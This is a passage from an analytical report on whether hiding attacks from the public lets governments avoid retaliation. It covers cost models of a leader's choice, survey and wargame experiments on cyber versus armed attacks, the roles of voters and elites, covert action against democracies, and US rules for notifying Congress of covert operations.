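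The earlier model can show how convincing such a reply has to be. In that model, doing nothing costs a leader g + qK (the forgone gain from retaliating plus the public's penalty for inaction), and armed retaliation costs c. Now add a cyber reply that satisfies a share f of the public's demand but does nothing to deter the next attack. If its own risk of escalation costs d, the leader's loss is

g + (1 − f)qK + d

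The table uses the earlier invented values for a widely known attack (g = 2, q = 0.8, K = 6, c = 5) and sets d at 1.

| Leader's choice | Loss if the cyber reply satisfies 50% of the demand | Loss if it satisfies 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Cyber reply | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| Armed reply | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The leader responds with armed force if a cyberattack would satisfy less than about 58 per cent of the public's demand for retaliation, and with a cyberattack if it would satisfy more. In the latter case, the leader can avoid armed retaliation even though the whole country is talking about the original attack. This restraint would not depend on secrecy, so it would weaken the link between exposure and war.

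However, a cyber reply cannot satisfy voters who never hear of it. *How to De-Escalate a Cyber Conflict* (2022) recommends responding out of public view so that the other side can stop more easily. It cites a Defense Science Board report on "quiet punishment" that the adversary's leaders would notice but that would not "box them in" politically. A leader who publicizes the reply gains credit at home but exposes the adversary's government to public pressure that secrecy would have spared it. The least risky option may be an announced cyberattack that does so little harm that the adversary's citizens don't care, which is roughly what Shandler describes.

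Polling casts some doubt on the claim that voters are captivated by cyber power. In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Recognize Cyber Threats, Are Divided on Best Response*, 38 per cent thought launching cyberattacks on Russia over its aggression in Ukraine was a good idea, 33 per cent thought it a bad one and 29 per cent were unsure, while 68 per cent supported economic sanctions. Support for cyberattacks was close to the 35 per cent support for sending American soldiers to Ukraine to help without fighting, which suggests that many people see cyberattacks as a serious step.

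These figures are compatible with Shandler's findings, because his participants judged a president who had already acted. People may be reluctant to start a cyberattack and still give a leader credit for one afterwards. Seeing it as a serious step could even make them more satisfied with the response, since a trivial gesture would not satisfy anyone who wanted force. But Leal and Musgrave found that people like to respond in kind, which suggests that a cyberattack would satisfy them less as a response to a bombing than as a response to another cyberattack.

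A response that satisfies voters also doesn't necessarily stop the attacker. An American operation disabled the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm, on election day in 2018. The Washington Post reported that there was no evidence the operation had dissuaded Moscow from further cyberattacks. If the attacks continue, the same response may satisfy voters less.

### Whether survey answers would survive a crisis

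All this evidence comes from people who had little at stake. *Wargames as Data* (2023) points out that survey experiments are short, so respondents may answer without weighing the consequences, and that their answers tend to match their ideals more closely than their behaviour. Surveys also leave out strategic interaction, since a respondent who approves a cyberattack never faces the adversary's response.

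Surveys could understate or overstate public support for retaliation. A person who thinks of themselves as peaceful may reject retaliation in a survey and demand it after a real attack, while someone who approves air strikes in a survey may lose enthusiasm when the other side can strike back. The bias probably also differs between cyber and kinetic attacks, which would distort comparisons between them. A real bombing would fill television screens with ruins and grieving families, while a data theft would produce pictures of office buildings, so surveys may well understate the difference in how the public would react to the two. For a cyberattack that shut down heating or hospitals for weeks, surveys could instead overstate the difference, because a short written scenario conveys little of what that would be like.

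Interactive games provide a partial check. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes simulations in which players representing the Chinese leadership preferred to wait, gather intelligence and lobby diplomatically. A survey experiment with 800 people recruited online gave similar results, with 52 per cent choosing to de-escalate, 30 per cent minor diplomatic or economic escalation and 18 per cent escalatory offensive options. Sukin and Hedgecock also cite a Naval War College wargame in which officers were cautious about using cyber operations because they feared retaliation. The similar results across methods are reassuring, but players know they are in a game and have no voters to answer to.

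The bigger worry is that cyberattacks may have a different effect during a crisis. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that in the relative peace since 1991, cyber operations have relieved pressure by giving leaders non-lethal options that look less threatening than conventional weapons, but that other features of the same capabilities are likely to provoke and destabilise in an acute crisis. For example, if armies are already moving, a disruption that would otherwise seem a mild reply might look like preparation for an invasion.

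The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* likewise advises policymakers to temper or abandon any hope that cyber operations will offer a way out of a crisis. No two nuclear-armed powers of similar strength have used cyber operations against each other in a military crisis. Shandler's experiment shows that voters might accept a cyber response as sufficient, but it cannot show that the targeted government would see it as a way to end the crisis.

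### SolarWinds and other real attacks

The theft of data through SolarWinds software in 2020 tested public reactions to a real intrusion. The hackers reached the Pentagon, the Treasury, intelligence agencies and nuclear laboratories, and The National Interest called it probably the most significant hack of the United States to date. Politicians from both parties called for retaliation. Senator Mitt Romney described the hack as an "invasion", and President-elect Joe Biden promised substantial penalties for those responsible, but President Trump said the media had exaggerated it.

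The public was less eager than many of these politicians. In the SolarWinds poll, 42 per cent preferred sanctions and the same share preferred a cyber or physical attack on Russia. Another 9 per cent wanted only a public denunciation and 6 per cent wanted no response. When the pollsters described a hypothetical Russian-sponsored "physical, in-person attack" that led to the theft of large amounts of personal data, more than two-thirds preferred an offensive response, at least 24 points more than after the real hack.

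Because both cases involved stolen information, the gap appears to support the means-based theory strongly, but the comparison is loose. The hypothetical version used the word "attack" and stated Russia's role as a fact, whereas Russia had denied the real hack. People may imagine that an in-person attack involves violence. The published figures are also hard to reconcile. Support for an offensive response adds up to 59 per cent among men and 40 per cent among women, which would put the average in a balanced sample near 50 per cent instead of 42. Even at 50 per cent, support would be well below the level for the physical attack.

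The SolarWinds hack was front-page news, so secrecy from the public can't explain the mild reaction. The intrusion had been running since March 2020, but American officials didn't discover it until December, so they couldn't have been showing restraint before then. Some people may have doubted Russia's guilt. But most scholars, according to The National Interest, regard such hacks as intelligence gathering, an accepted part of statecraft, rather than attacks. The United States also spies on Russia, and would have trouble arguing that stealing secrets justifies a military response. In April 2021 the Biden administration responded with sanctions and expelled ten Russian diplomats.

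Spying cannot be the whole explanation, because governments have also reacted mildly to attempted sabotage. In 2020 Israeli authorities announced that they had stopped a cyberattack intended to add chlorine to the country's water, and linked it to Iran. Shandler and colleagues describe Israel's public military response as muted, and say the same of the American response after Russian hackers gained access to the control rooms of power plants. They argue that citizens would surely have demanded a much stronger response if foreign agents had physically broken into the same sites. The Israeli government publicised the attack itself, so it was not relying on secrecy to avoid pressure. It could also present the incident as a success, which is easier than explaining why nobody has been held responsible for poisoning citizens.

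Yehonatan Abramson and Gil Baram studied public cyber intrusions in the Gulf. According to Sukin and Hedgecock, the study found that governments chose face-saving, de-escalatory responses even when they were highly confident who was responsible. This too suggests that governments can show restraint after a cyberattack even when the public knows about it and there is little doubt who carried it out.

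Cyberattacks during or just before a war are harder to interpret. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Cyber Wars That Weren't*, Russia launched a wave of significant cyberattacks on Ukraine a month before its full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukraine did not respond with force, but it had a large Russian army on its border and strong reason to avoid giving Moscow a pretext. In June 2025 Israel opened its war against Iran with surprise air strikes and appears to have waited nearly a week before launching a major cyberattack. Iran had already fired missiles at Israel by then, so the cyberattacks cannot have caused its decision to retaliate. Their effect on public opinion also cannot be separated from that of the simultaneous, lethal bombing.

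Deaths are the hardest factor to test outside a survey. None of the cyberattacks in this report that met with restraint is known to have killed anyone directly, and Shandler and colleagues wrote in 2021 that verified fatal cases of cyber terrorism were still rare. Past cases therefore cannot show whether a government that stayed calm after a data theft would do the same after a cyberattack that derailed a train. Only the experiments address that question, and they suggest the government would face a public nearly as angry as after a bombing.

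There is some evidence from the opposite combination, a physical attack that both governments kept quiet about. Israel bombed a nuclear reactor under construction in Syria in 2007 and said nothing about its role for more than a decade, and Syria did not retaliate. *How to De-Escalate a Cyber Conflict* uses the case to show that a victim can calm a conflict by not acknowledging an attack that its public has not seen. But it adds that Syria knew any effective response would risk unacceptable escalation. That would have been a good reason to hold back even if the Syrian public had seen the attack.

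## Whether hawkish pressure comes from the public or from elites

A public that wants revenge matters to the domestic explanation only if leaders act on its wishes, and political scientists disagree about whether they do. Some argue that leaders fear voters and make decisions to suit them. Others think voters take their opinions about war from politicians, officers and commentators, so the pressure starts with elites. A third group argues that citizens form their own views from their values and the people around them.

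If the pressure to retaliate comes from voters, a government can avoid it by hiding an attack from them. But generals and legislators who know about the attack may still demand retaliation.

### Israeli legislators and a raid into Lebanon

The most direct evidence that public opinion moves leaders comes from Israel. In *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019) report an experiment on current and former members of the Knesset, the Israeli parliament. They contacted 288 of them in the summer of 2015, and 87 replied. About three-quarters of the respondents had left the Knesset, but 43 per cent had served as a minister or deputy minister.

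The questionnaire, printed in *Supplementary Information for "Public Opinion and Decisions about Military Force in Democracies"*, described ten armed terrorists who came through a tunnel from Lebanon to take hostages. Several Israeli soldiers were wounded, and some of the attackers escaped. The government was considering sending special forces and aircraft against the group's bases in Lebanon, and the security establishment was divided. Half the legislators, chosen at random, read that more than 75 per cent of voters wanted the strike and that citizens were demonstrating for it. The others read that the same share opposed it.

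Legislators were more willing to use force when the public favoured it. Tomz and colleagues also asked them whether a government that refused to fight a war the public strongly wanted would lose support in the polls, lose seats, struggle to pass other policies or fall. The legislators believed that defying public opinion would cause serious political damage. This comes close to measuring how much inaction would hurt a government, although the question did not mention a prior attack.

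With about 43 people in each group, the difference between them has a margin of error of around 21 percentage points, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The scenario also made public opinion unusually likely to matter, because the security establishment was split and the legislators knew exactly what voters wanted. The polls might have made less difference if every general had recommended the strike.

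Voters can also influence policy by choosing who governs. Tomz and colleagues asked citizens in Israel and the United States to compare invented parties or candidates that differed at random in their policies and personal characteristics. Security policy affected people's choices as much as economic or religious policy, and far more than the politicians' gender, race or experience.

Secrecy does not weaken this second kind of influence. In the earlier model of a leader's decision, voters who threaten to punish inaction raise K, the domestic penalty, which matters only to the extent that the public knows about the attack. Voters who elect a hawk instead raise g, the leader's own gain from retaliating, so a hawkish president who learns of a secret attack will want to respond even if voters never hear of it.

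Public opinion may also matter less for retaliation than for starting a conflict. *Atomic Responsiveness* (Herzog 2025) describes an experiment on British parliamentarians and on American and British policy officials. Strong public support made them notably more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country that had none, but the effect was weaker when they considered retaliating for a nuclear attack. Nuclear war is an extreme case, but the weaker effect is more relevant here because the domestic explanation concerns retaliation.

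### What leaders think the public wants

Leaders have to estimate how voters would react, and they often get it wrong. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared surveys of 4,852 American foreign policy professionals with surveys of 13,687 ordinary Americans between 2004 and 2024. The professionals came from government agencies, Congress, universities, think tanks, the media and interest groups. They consistently thought the public was more inward-looking than it was. Across 24 questions, their estimates were almost uncorrelated with the public's views.

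The researchers describe an estimate of this kind as a mixture of two guesses:

estimate = D × own view + (1 − D) × stereotype

Here D runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similar the official believes the public is to themselves. As a hypothetical example, suppose an official's own support for an air strike is 80 on a 100-point scale, public support according to the official's stereotype is 30, and D is 0.2. The official would estimate public support at 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 30 = 40, even if it is actually 65.

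One of the surveys included an experiment about sending American troops to repel an invasion in Africa. The professionals underestimated public support for the mission by 43 percentage points when NATO endorsed it and by 28 when NATO opposed it. Officials who make the same mistake after an attack would feel less pressure to retaliate than the polls imply. But officials who think the public is isolationist about fighting in Africa may still expect it to want revenge when the victims are American, and the surveys did not test that.

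Leaders can also respond to a public reaction that they expect but that never comes. After 18 American soldiers died in the battle of Mogadishu in 1993, the Clinton administration withdrew from Somalia because officials presumed that opinion would turn against the mission. Polls at the time showed that Americans were more willing to stay than the White House assumed. Secrecy might therefore make restraint easier even when voters would have stayed calm, because the pressure comes from the anger a leader expects.

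### Voters who follow elites

Adam Berinsky argued in *In Time of War* (2009) that Americans judge wars largely by watching politicians they trust or distrust. When leaders of both parties support a war, most of their voters do too, and when the leaders disagree, voters split along party lines. Berinsky found that many Americans did not know how many U.S. soldiers had died in Iraq, and that telling them the correct number barely changed their support for the war.

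If this is right, news of an attack may create little pressure by itself. Voters would wait to see whether politicians they trust demanded revenge or urged patience. Politicians can also turn a rival country's success into a domestic crisis, as some historians think American politicians did after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957.

The influence of elites varies by subject. *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues* (Guisinger and Saunders 2016) argues that experiments on a single issue hide this variation. It predicts that when the parties' voters do not already disagree on an issue, elite cues work mainly by giving people information, but when they do disagree, people accept or reject a cue according to which party it comes from. If a laboratory were sabotaged, cues about who did it would probably work as information at first, because few citizens would have a prior opinion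 and most would depend on officials for the evidence. People could start judging the cues by party if one party accused the other of inventing or ignoring the attack.

Some people resist elite cues. Alley (2023) grouped the voters of each American party by how isolationist they were and how readily they favoured force, then tested whether cues from their own party changed their views on alliances. The cues influenced voters extensively across these groups, but some individuals held rigid attitudes. If views on retaliation respond to cues in a similar way, a president who wanted to hold back could calm many supporters but not all.

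Elites may also decide whether the public finds out about an attack. Baum and Potter argue in *War and Democratic Constraint* that citizens can hold a government to account only if a strong, independent opposition exposes its mistakes and a robust press spreads the news. On this view, voters' anger is real, but someone has to alert them. An opposition leader who learned of a hidden attack in a secret briefing would have a motive to leak it if the government had done nothing, because the leak would make the government look weak.

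Saunders (2024), in *The Insiders' Game*, argues that the main limits on democratic leaders' decisions about war come from elites. The book focuses on presidential advisers, legislators and military officials. It cites Lyndon Johnson and Richard Nixon, who continued or escalated the Vietnam War despite strong or rising public opposition, and Barack Obama, who did the same in Afghanistan. In an interview with the Cato Institute, Saunders also discusses the public's "rational ignorance" of foreign policy. A single voter has so little influence over a war that studying it may not be worth the time.

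Saunders argues that elite politics has a hawkish bias. A president with a dovish reputation needs the support of hawkish insiders, who can block other policies or tell the press that the president is weak. The president may therefore agree to use more force than either the president or the public wants. This is close to Carson's explanation for secrecy, except that these hawks often have access to the secret.

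The examples of Vietnam and Afghanistan are of limited use, however, because leaders there fought on when the public wanted less war, while the domestic explanation depends on leaders giving in when the public wants more. A president can defy a tired public for years if legislators keep funding the war. Ignoring a public that has just suffered an attack might be harder, because inaction gives the president's rivals something to criticize immediately.

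Polls from Israel show how quickly opinion can move once a government has acted. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Israel at War*, just before the 2026 war with Iran 53 per cent of Israeli Jews supported joining the United States in an attack, while 41 per cent preferred a more limited policy of responding to events. After the war began, 93 per cent supported the operation in the institute's *"Operation Roaring Lion" Survey*. The questions differed, so the 40-point gap is not an exact measure of the increase, but it is hard to explain by wording alone. Among Arab citizens, support was 29 per cent before the war and 26 per cent after it began.

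In a poll reported by The Jerusalem Post, 77 per cent of Jewish opposition voters in Israel supported the attack, although only 9 per cent trusted Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. They were therefore not simply following him. Of these voters, 81 per cent were worried about external threats, compared with 60 per cent of coalition voters. They may have taken their cue from the army or opposition politicians, or judged the danger for themselves. The figures cannot separate these possibilities, but they suggest that a leader who wants to use force need not wait for the public to demand it.

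### Values and peers

In *A Bottom-Up Theory of Public Opinion about Foreign Policy* (2017), Joshua Kertzer and Thomas Zeitzoff accept that most people know little about foreign affairs, but argue that they still form opinions by applying general principles, such as a belief in toughness or in cooperation, to new events. In five survey experiments, they also found that cues from social peers influenced people at least as much as cues from political elites.

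*Elite Cues or Social Cues?*, an article in Harvard's Epicenter, describes a similar result. Participants became significantly more supportive of a policy after learning that other people in the survey supported it, and less supportive after learning that others opposed it. One of the policies was American compliance with an international body that settles investment disputes, a subject on which few people probably had firm views. The effect of cues from party elites varied greatly between issues, and Trump voters cared much less than others about what party elites in Washington thought.

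The experiments on hypothetical attacks provide some support for this view. Bloch and McManus's participants formed strong opinions about sunken tankers within minutes of reading about them, without any politician telling them what to think. But those first opinions might change after weeks of hearing from politicians.

If Kertzer and Zeitzoff are right, a leader cannot prevent public anger by persuading the opposition to stay quiet, because citizens can encourage one another to demand revenge without help from Congress. They still need to know that an attack has taken place, so hiding it would work as well as if leaders feared voters and elites had no influence. If news of the attack leaked, an agreement between party leaders could still limit the pressure under Berinsky's theory but might fail under Kertzer and Zeitzoff's.

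### Historical doubts about audience costs

Historians and political scientists have looked for leaders who suffered politically at home in real crises, and have found few. Marc Trachtenberg's *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012) examined about a dozen crises between great powers and found little evidence that the fear of backing down from a public threat played a significant role. Snyder and Borghard reached a similar conclusion about crises since 1945.

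Both studies concern broken threats, so some of their findings barely apply to the cost of inaction. Snyder and Borghard found that leaders usually avoid clear threats because they want to keep their options open. This makes audience costs rare, but avoiding threats does not protect a leader who ignores an attack. Their evidence about national honour supports the idea of a cost of inaction.

Snyder and Borghard also argue that citizens care more about the substance of a policy than about whether the leader's actions match earlier words. Citizens who judge policies by their results might forgive a leader for doing nothing if the crisis ended well, or if retaliation looked likely to make matters worse. The penalty for inaction would then be small when a leader has good reasons for restraint.

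Ronald Reagan suffered little political damage from not retaliating for the Beirut bombing of October 1983, in which a truck bomb killed 241 American service members. His advisers discussed a reprisal, but Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger opposed it, and it never took place. American troops left Beirut a few months later, and in November 1984 Reagan won 49 of the 50 states. The invasion of Grenada two days after the bombing may have protected his reputation for toughness, and the evidence about who was responsible for the bombing was incomplete. Even so, the case shows that an open and very deadly attack doesn't always create irresistible pressure to retaliate.

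Severe penalties for inaction may also be rare in the historical record because leaders who expect them retaliate to avoid them. For example, 20 leaders from the earlier model might face a widely known attack, with g = 2, c = 5 and q = 0.8. Ten would suffer a domestic penalty of 6 for inaction, and the other ten a penalty of 2. As in the earlier table, the first ten retaliate and the other ten hold back. A historian who studied every case of inaction would find only small penalties and might conclude that leaders have little to fear from the public, even though that fear led half of them to retaliate.

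The absence of leaders punished for inaction is therefore weak evidence that inaction would go unpunished. Better evidence would come from records of leaders who retaliated and said in private that the public had left them no choice. Trachtenberg looked at what leaders said and thought, and at what happened to them afterwards, so the study is harder to dismiss on these grounds. But it concerned threats, and a comparable study of unanswered attacks would bear more directly on secrecy.

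### When insiders know and voters do not

The earlier model gave a leader only one domestic audience. To add insiders, let r be the share of influential advisers, officers and legislators who know of the attack, and let E be the price they can make the leader pay for doing nothing. They might resign, block legislation or criticise the leader in public. The leader now retaliates if

g + qK + rE > c

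The table uses invented values, with g = 2, c = 5 and r = 0.8 throughout, so most insiders know of the attack even when voters do not.

| Source of the pressure | K | E | Hidden from voters (q = 0.1) | Widely known (q = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters alone | 6 | 0 | 2.6: holds back | 6.8: retaliates |
| Insiders alone | 0 | 6 | 6.8: retaliates | 6.8: retaliates |
| Voters and insiders equally | 3 | 3 | 4.7: holds back | 6.8: retaliates |
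| Voters want retaliation, insiders oppose it | 6 | −3 | 0.2: holds back | 4.4: holds back |

If the two penalties always add up to 6, hiding the attack from voters prevents retaliation only when the voters' penalty is at least about 43 per cent of the total. Below that share, the insiders' penalty alone is enough to make the leader retaliate.

Insiders may also want restraint, as Weinberger did. In American surveys, national security elites have been significantly more reluctant than the public to support using nuclear weapons. In the last row of the table, a dovish inner circle keeps the leader from retaliating even after the attack becomes widely known. If an attack stayed hidden, a historian might credit secrecy for restraint that the leader's advisers had caused.

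The model treats the two audiences as separate, but insiders often have power because they can appeal to voters. A general's threat to resign over a secret attack worries a leader mainly because journalists will ask why the general left. If the law or personal loyalty keeps the general quiet, E is smaller and secrecy protects the leader better. Leaders who don't face free elections also have to worry about insiders, though popular nationalism may add to the pressure in a country such as China.

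A leader may also satisfy insiders with a secret reprisal, which hawkish legislators can learn about in the kind of closed briefing that Carson describes. Outside observers would then mistakenly record the case as restraint, which is another reason to be careful with lists of covert attacks that apparently went unanswered.

### The West Point cadets

Sukin and Hedgecock's experiment gives some idea of what military insiders might demand. The cadets were not yet officers, but most were in their last two years at the academy and would soon join the army. Officers' opinions can also influence civilians. Experiments in France, Israel, Britain and the United States have found that public support for a military operation depends on whether people believe soldiers favour it.

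In the Somali scenario, Sukin and Hedgecock classified 40.7 per cent of the cadets' choices as escalation after a cyberattack, but only 5.0 per cent after an armed attack. They also counted more escalation after attacks by insurgents (27.5 per cent) than after attacks by Iran's army (13.5 per cent). These results seem to show that more deniable attacks make officers more aggressive.

The list of responses accounts for some of this difference. Its strongest option was an armed strike on a state, so cadets who read that Iran's army had carried out an armed attack could match it but not escalate. Cadets who read about a cyberattack by Iranian-backed insurgents could escalate with an armed strike on the insurgents, an armed strike on Iran or a cyber operation against Iran.

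Sukin and Hedgecock acknowledge the problem but argue that real conflicts have the same feature, since a country that has already suffered a severe attack has fewer ways to escalate. They also compared the cadets' choices with what random choice would have produced. The table shows their figures for attacks by Iranian-backed insurgents.

| Attack | Choice | Milder response | Matching response | Escalation |
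|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Random | 43% | 14% | 43% |
| Cyber | Cadets | 16% | 30% | 54% |
| Armed | Random | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Armed | Cadets | 43% | 48% | 9% |

The cadets escalated more often than random choice would predict after the cyberattack and much less often after the armed one. Under the same coding rules for all three kinds of attacker, random choice across the whole experiment would lead to escalation roughly 38 per cent of the time after a cyberattack and 19 per cent after an armed attack. The list of options alone could therefore produce a gap of about 19 percentage points, roughly half the 36-point gap that Sukin and Hedgecock observed. Between insurgents and Iran's army, the list would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, so that comparison provides little evidence that proxies provoke escalation.

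Showing that cadets did not choose at random doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the same armed strike on the insurgents counts as escalation after a cyberattack but as a matching response after an armed attack. Sukin and Hedgecock found similar results with two simpler definitions of escalation, but under those definitions, too, no response can exceed the most severe attacks.

About a third of the cadets wanted to respond to a cyberattack with armed force. Two of the researchers' statistical models together imply that this share was about 27 percentage points higher after an armed attack. Only 12 per cent chose a cyber response to an armed attack, which suggests that few cadets saw cyber operations as an adequate substitute for force.

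The most dangerous response, an armed strike on Iran, had the support of 27 per cent of cadets when Iran's army carried out the attack, but only 7 per cent when an Iranian-backed group did. Yet 71 per cent of the cadets who read about that group thought it had strong ties to Iran, so not knowing about those ties cannot explain most of the drop. The cadets may have thought that Iran had not ordered this particular attack, or that it was fairer and safer to punish the people who carried it out.

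When the story named no sponsor, 58 per cent of cadets guessed that a state was behind the insurgents. Of all the cadets given this version, 72 per cent still chose to retaliate against the insurgents and only 8 per cent against the suspected state. Using a proxy may thus give an attacker some protection from retaliation even when well-informed people suspect it.

The cadets mostly cited proportion, deterrence and the danger of a larger war to explain their choices. One wrote that attacking Iran directly would have "much broader consequences" than attacking the insurgents. Few mentioned political repercussions, and the examples Sukin and Hedgecock give are about how others would see the United States, such as the fear that it would appear to be "in the wrong". The published list of common words in the cadets' answers includes forms of "proportion", "kill", "war" and "deter", but no words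 that refer to voters or elections.

This does not show that presidents ignore voters. The cadets do not face election, and they were asked what the United States should do, not what would be politically safe. Their values mattered, much as Kertzer and Zeitzoff would expect. Cadets with more vengeful attitudes were more likely to escalate and those with more globalist views less likely, while party affiliation had no detectable effect.

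Whatever the attack, most cadets wanted the United States to respond with either armed force or a cyber operation. If serving officers share this view, the government would still face demands for retaliation from within even if it hid an attack from voters, though those demands might be for a limited strike on the proxy.

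## How far secrecy frees the attacking government from debate at home

A secret attack spares the attacking government from having to justify itself to most of its own voters and insiders. American evidence suggests that presidents gain some freedom this way. But voters care more about whether an operation worked than about whether the government hid it, and presidents have worried more about legislators than about voters.

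### Covert force between democracies

Established democracies almost never fight open wars against each other, a pattern that political scientists call the democratic peace. One explanation is that voters would not stand for such a war. Crandall, Cox and colleagues (2018), in *Covert Operations, Wars, Detainee Destinations, and the Psychology of Democratic Peace*, argue that the public would see open aggression against another democracy as illegitimate, so democratic governments that want to attack one anyway do it covertly. Forsythe (1992), in *Democracy, War, and Covert Action*, lists six elected governments against which the United States used or threatened covert force during the Cold War: Iran, Guatemala, Indonesia, Brazil, Chile and Nicaragua.

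Chile is the case scholars discuss most. Salvador Allende, a Marxist, won the presidency in 1970, and the Chilean armed forces overthrew him in 1973. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, the CIA had begun a programme against Allende's government by August 1971. The agency widened its contacts in the Chilean military, tried to divide the governing coalition, supported opposition parties, helped hostile media outlets and spread propaganda.

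Downes and Lilley (2010), in *Overt Peace, Covert War?*, point out that participants in the debate about covert intervention had failed to separate several theories of the democratic peace. *Democratic Peace and Covert War*, a study of the Chilean case, separates two of them. In one, leaders share norms of peaceful conflict resolution. In the other, public opinion and democratic checks and balances restrain leaders who might otherwise fight. The study concludes that Chile counts against the first theory, because leaders who held such norms would have rejected covert war too. The second theory survives, because public opinion cannot restrain a government whose actions the public doesn't know about.

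Chile is weaker evidence that American leaders were hiding from American voters. According to the National Security Archive's account, Washington kept its public conduct towards Allende correct to stop him from rallying Chilean nationalists against American interference. The United States also had legal reasons for secrecy. Secrecy let it intervene without an open debate, but the case doesn't show that the president would have lost one.

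### Whether voters punish secrecy, failure or the choice of target

Survey experiments suggest that American voters would have been fairly tolerant of covert intervention against democracies. *Democratic Peace and Covert Military Force* (Allison Carnegie, Joshua Kertzer and Keren Yarhi-Milo, 2023) found that respondents were more favourable to it than theories of the democratic peace assume. Even those who valued transparency most weighed it against the practical benefits they expected from covert action.

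Rachel Myrick, in *Why So Secretive?* (2020), compared the effects of secrecy and success. In November 2018 she ran three experiments, each with about 1,000 American adults. In one scenario, the US government decided to help rebels who were trying to overthrow a dictator who tortured people. Some participants read that the government had informed the public about the operation, and others that it had kept it completely secret. Participants rated their approval from 1 to 7, then learned whether the operation had succeeded and rated it again. Whether it had succeeded or failed, no Americans had died, but many civilians had.

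In the second experiment, some participants were also told that more than 80 per cent of the public opposed interfering. In the third, participants in the secret condition read that military experts had agreed secrecy would make no difference to the outcome. The table shows how many points each factor added to or took from average approval.

| Experiment | Secrecy, before the outcome was known | Secrecy, after the outcome was known | Success compared with failure |
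|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.59 | −0.18 | +1.20 |
| Second, with public opposition | −0.58 | −0.27 | +1.21 |
| Third, with no military need for secrecy | −0.89 | −0.50 | +1.19 |

People disliked secrecy, but much of the dislike faded once they knew how the operation had ended, perhaps because they had first assumed that a secret operation was more likely to fail. Whether the operation succeeded mattered about two and a half to six and a half times as much as whether it was secret.

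The figures allow a rough estimate of when secrecy raises a president's expected approval, even if the president is sure that the public will eventually find out. In the first experiment, secrecy lowers approval by 0.18 points and success raises it by 1.20, so secrecy must improve the chance of success by more than 0.18/1.20, or 15 percentage points. In the second experiment, the threshold is about 22 percentage points. A president who expects the secret to last can expect a smaller loss of approval from secrecy.

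However, covert operations often fail, and Preble reports O'Rourke's finding that most American attempts at covert regime change did not stay secret either. A president who expects voters to forgive a covert operation if it succeeds may therefore have to explain one that failed and was exposed, the outcome Myrick's participants liked least.

Myrick also tested whether voters especially resent secrecy when a government uses it to defy them. Reading that the public opposed the operation lowered approval by about 0.3 points before the outcome was known. Secrecy lowered approval by about 0.4 points among participants who had read of the opposition and 0.7 among those who had not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants therefore approved less of a president who defied the public secretly and was found out than of one who defied it openly, but they did not penalize secrecy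 more when the operation was unpopular.

Myrick (2023), in *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, found less tolerance for secrecy in a different setting. People accepted secret talks more readily when they involved sensitive information or when secrecy made an agreement more likely, and less readily when a government wanted to avoid criticism at home. The results may differ because participants in the earlier experiment had to work out for themselves why the government was hiding something. In a real scandal, opposition politicians would tell the public the motive.

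Governments can also reveal part of a secret. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) uses two survey experiments to argue that comments by unnamed officials can raise support for military action because they lead people to infer that the policy is succeeding. A president can thus gain some credit for a secret attack without defending it in public.

These experiments leave out the risk of retaliation, which is important in an attack on a rival state. The dictator in Myrick's scenario could not strike back at Americans. Voters who learned that their government had secretly bombed a laboratory in a nuclear-armed country might care more about not having been asked.

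### What a president has to tell Congress

For the first two decades of the CIA's existence, most legislators preferred not to know what it did. Nedal and Schramm (2025), in *Tip-toeing through the Tulips with Congress*, describe Senator Mike Mansfield's repeated attempts to create a joint committee on intelligence. One attempt failed by 27 votes to 59, although Mansfield's party had a majority. In 1966, the Senate Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, said of the agency's mistakes, "You can't discuss them."

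That changed in the 1970s, after the Vietnam War and revelations that the CIA had spied on Americans. The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House did so in 1977. The present rules come mostly from a 1980 act and a 1991 act that followed the Iran-Contra scandal.

1. The president approves the operation in a written "finding", which must explain that it supports an identifiable foreign policy objective and is important to national security. In an emergency the president can decide first, but must put the finding in writing within 48 hours. A finding cannot authorise an operation after the event.
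2. The president reports the finding to the House and Senate intelligence committees, normally before the operation begins. The committees can object, but they have no veto. Their strongest formal power is to persuade Congress to withhold money.
3. In extraordinary circumstances the president may tell only eight people: the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee, and the leaders of both parties in each house.
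4. If the president tells nobody in advance, the committees must hear about the operation "in a timely fashion", with an explanation for the delay.

The eight leaders cannot easily consult their colleagues or staff, let alone start a public debate. Even a fully briefed critic has few options, because a legislator who reveals the operation may break the law or the rules of Congress and will be accused of endangering lives.

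These rules do not apply to "traditional military activities", which the law excludes from the definition of covert action. Congress wrote the exception in 1991 and intended it for operations under a military commander, linked to current or expected hostilities, in which the United States would acknowledge its overall role. A commando raid before an invasion would qualify even if nobody announced the raid itself.

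The defence authorisation act for 2019 extended the exception to clandestine military operations in cyberspace. It defines these partly by the intention to hide the government's role, in almost the same words the law uses for covert action. If the CIA planned to wreck a foreign laboratory's equipment with malicious software, the president would have to sign a finding and report it to the intelligence committees. The military could do the same thing under an approved plan without a finding, but the Pentagon would have to notify the armed services and appropriations committees of a sensitive operation within 48 hours after it took place.

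Legislators still find out about some secret cyberattacks, but too late to argue against them. A president who wants to avoid debate has a reason to choose the military over the CIA and software over explosives.

British ministers have even more freedom. No statute requires them to tell Parliament about a covert operation before it begins. The Intelligence and Security Committee, a small group of members from both houses, can generally examine an operation only once it is over, unless the government agrees to an earlier inquiry. Myrick cites the historian Rory Cormac, who judges that Britain has used covert action regularly and has generally been better than the United States at keeping it secret.

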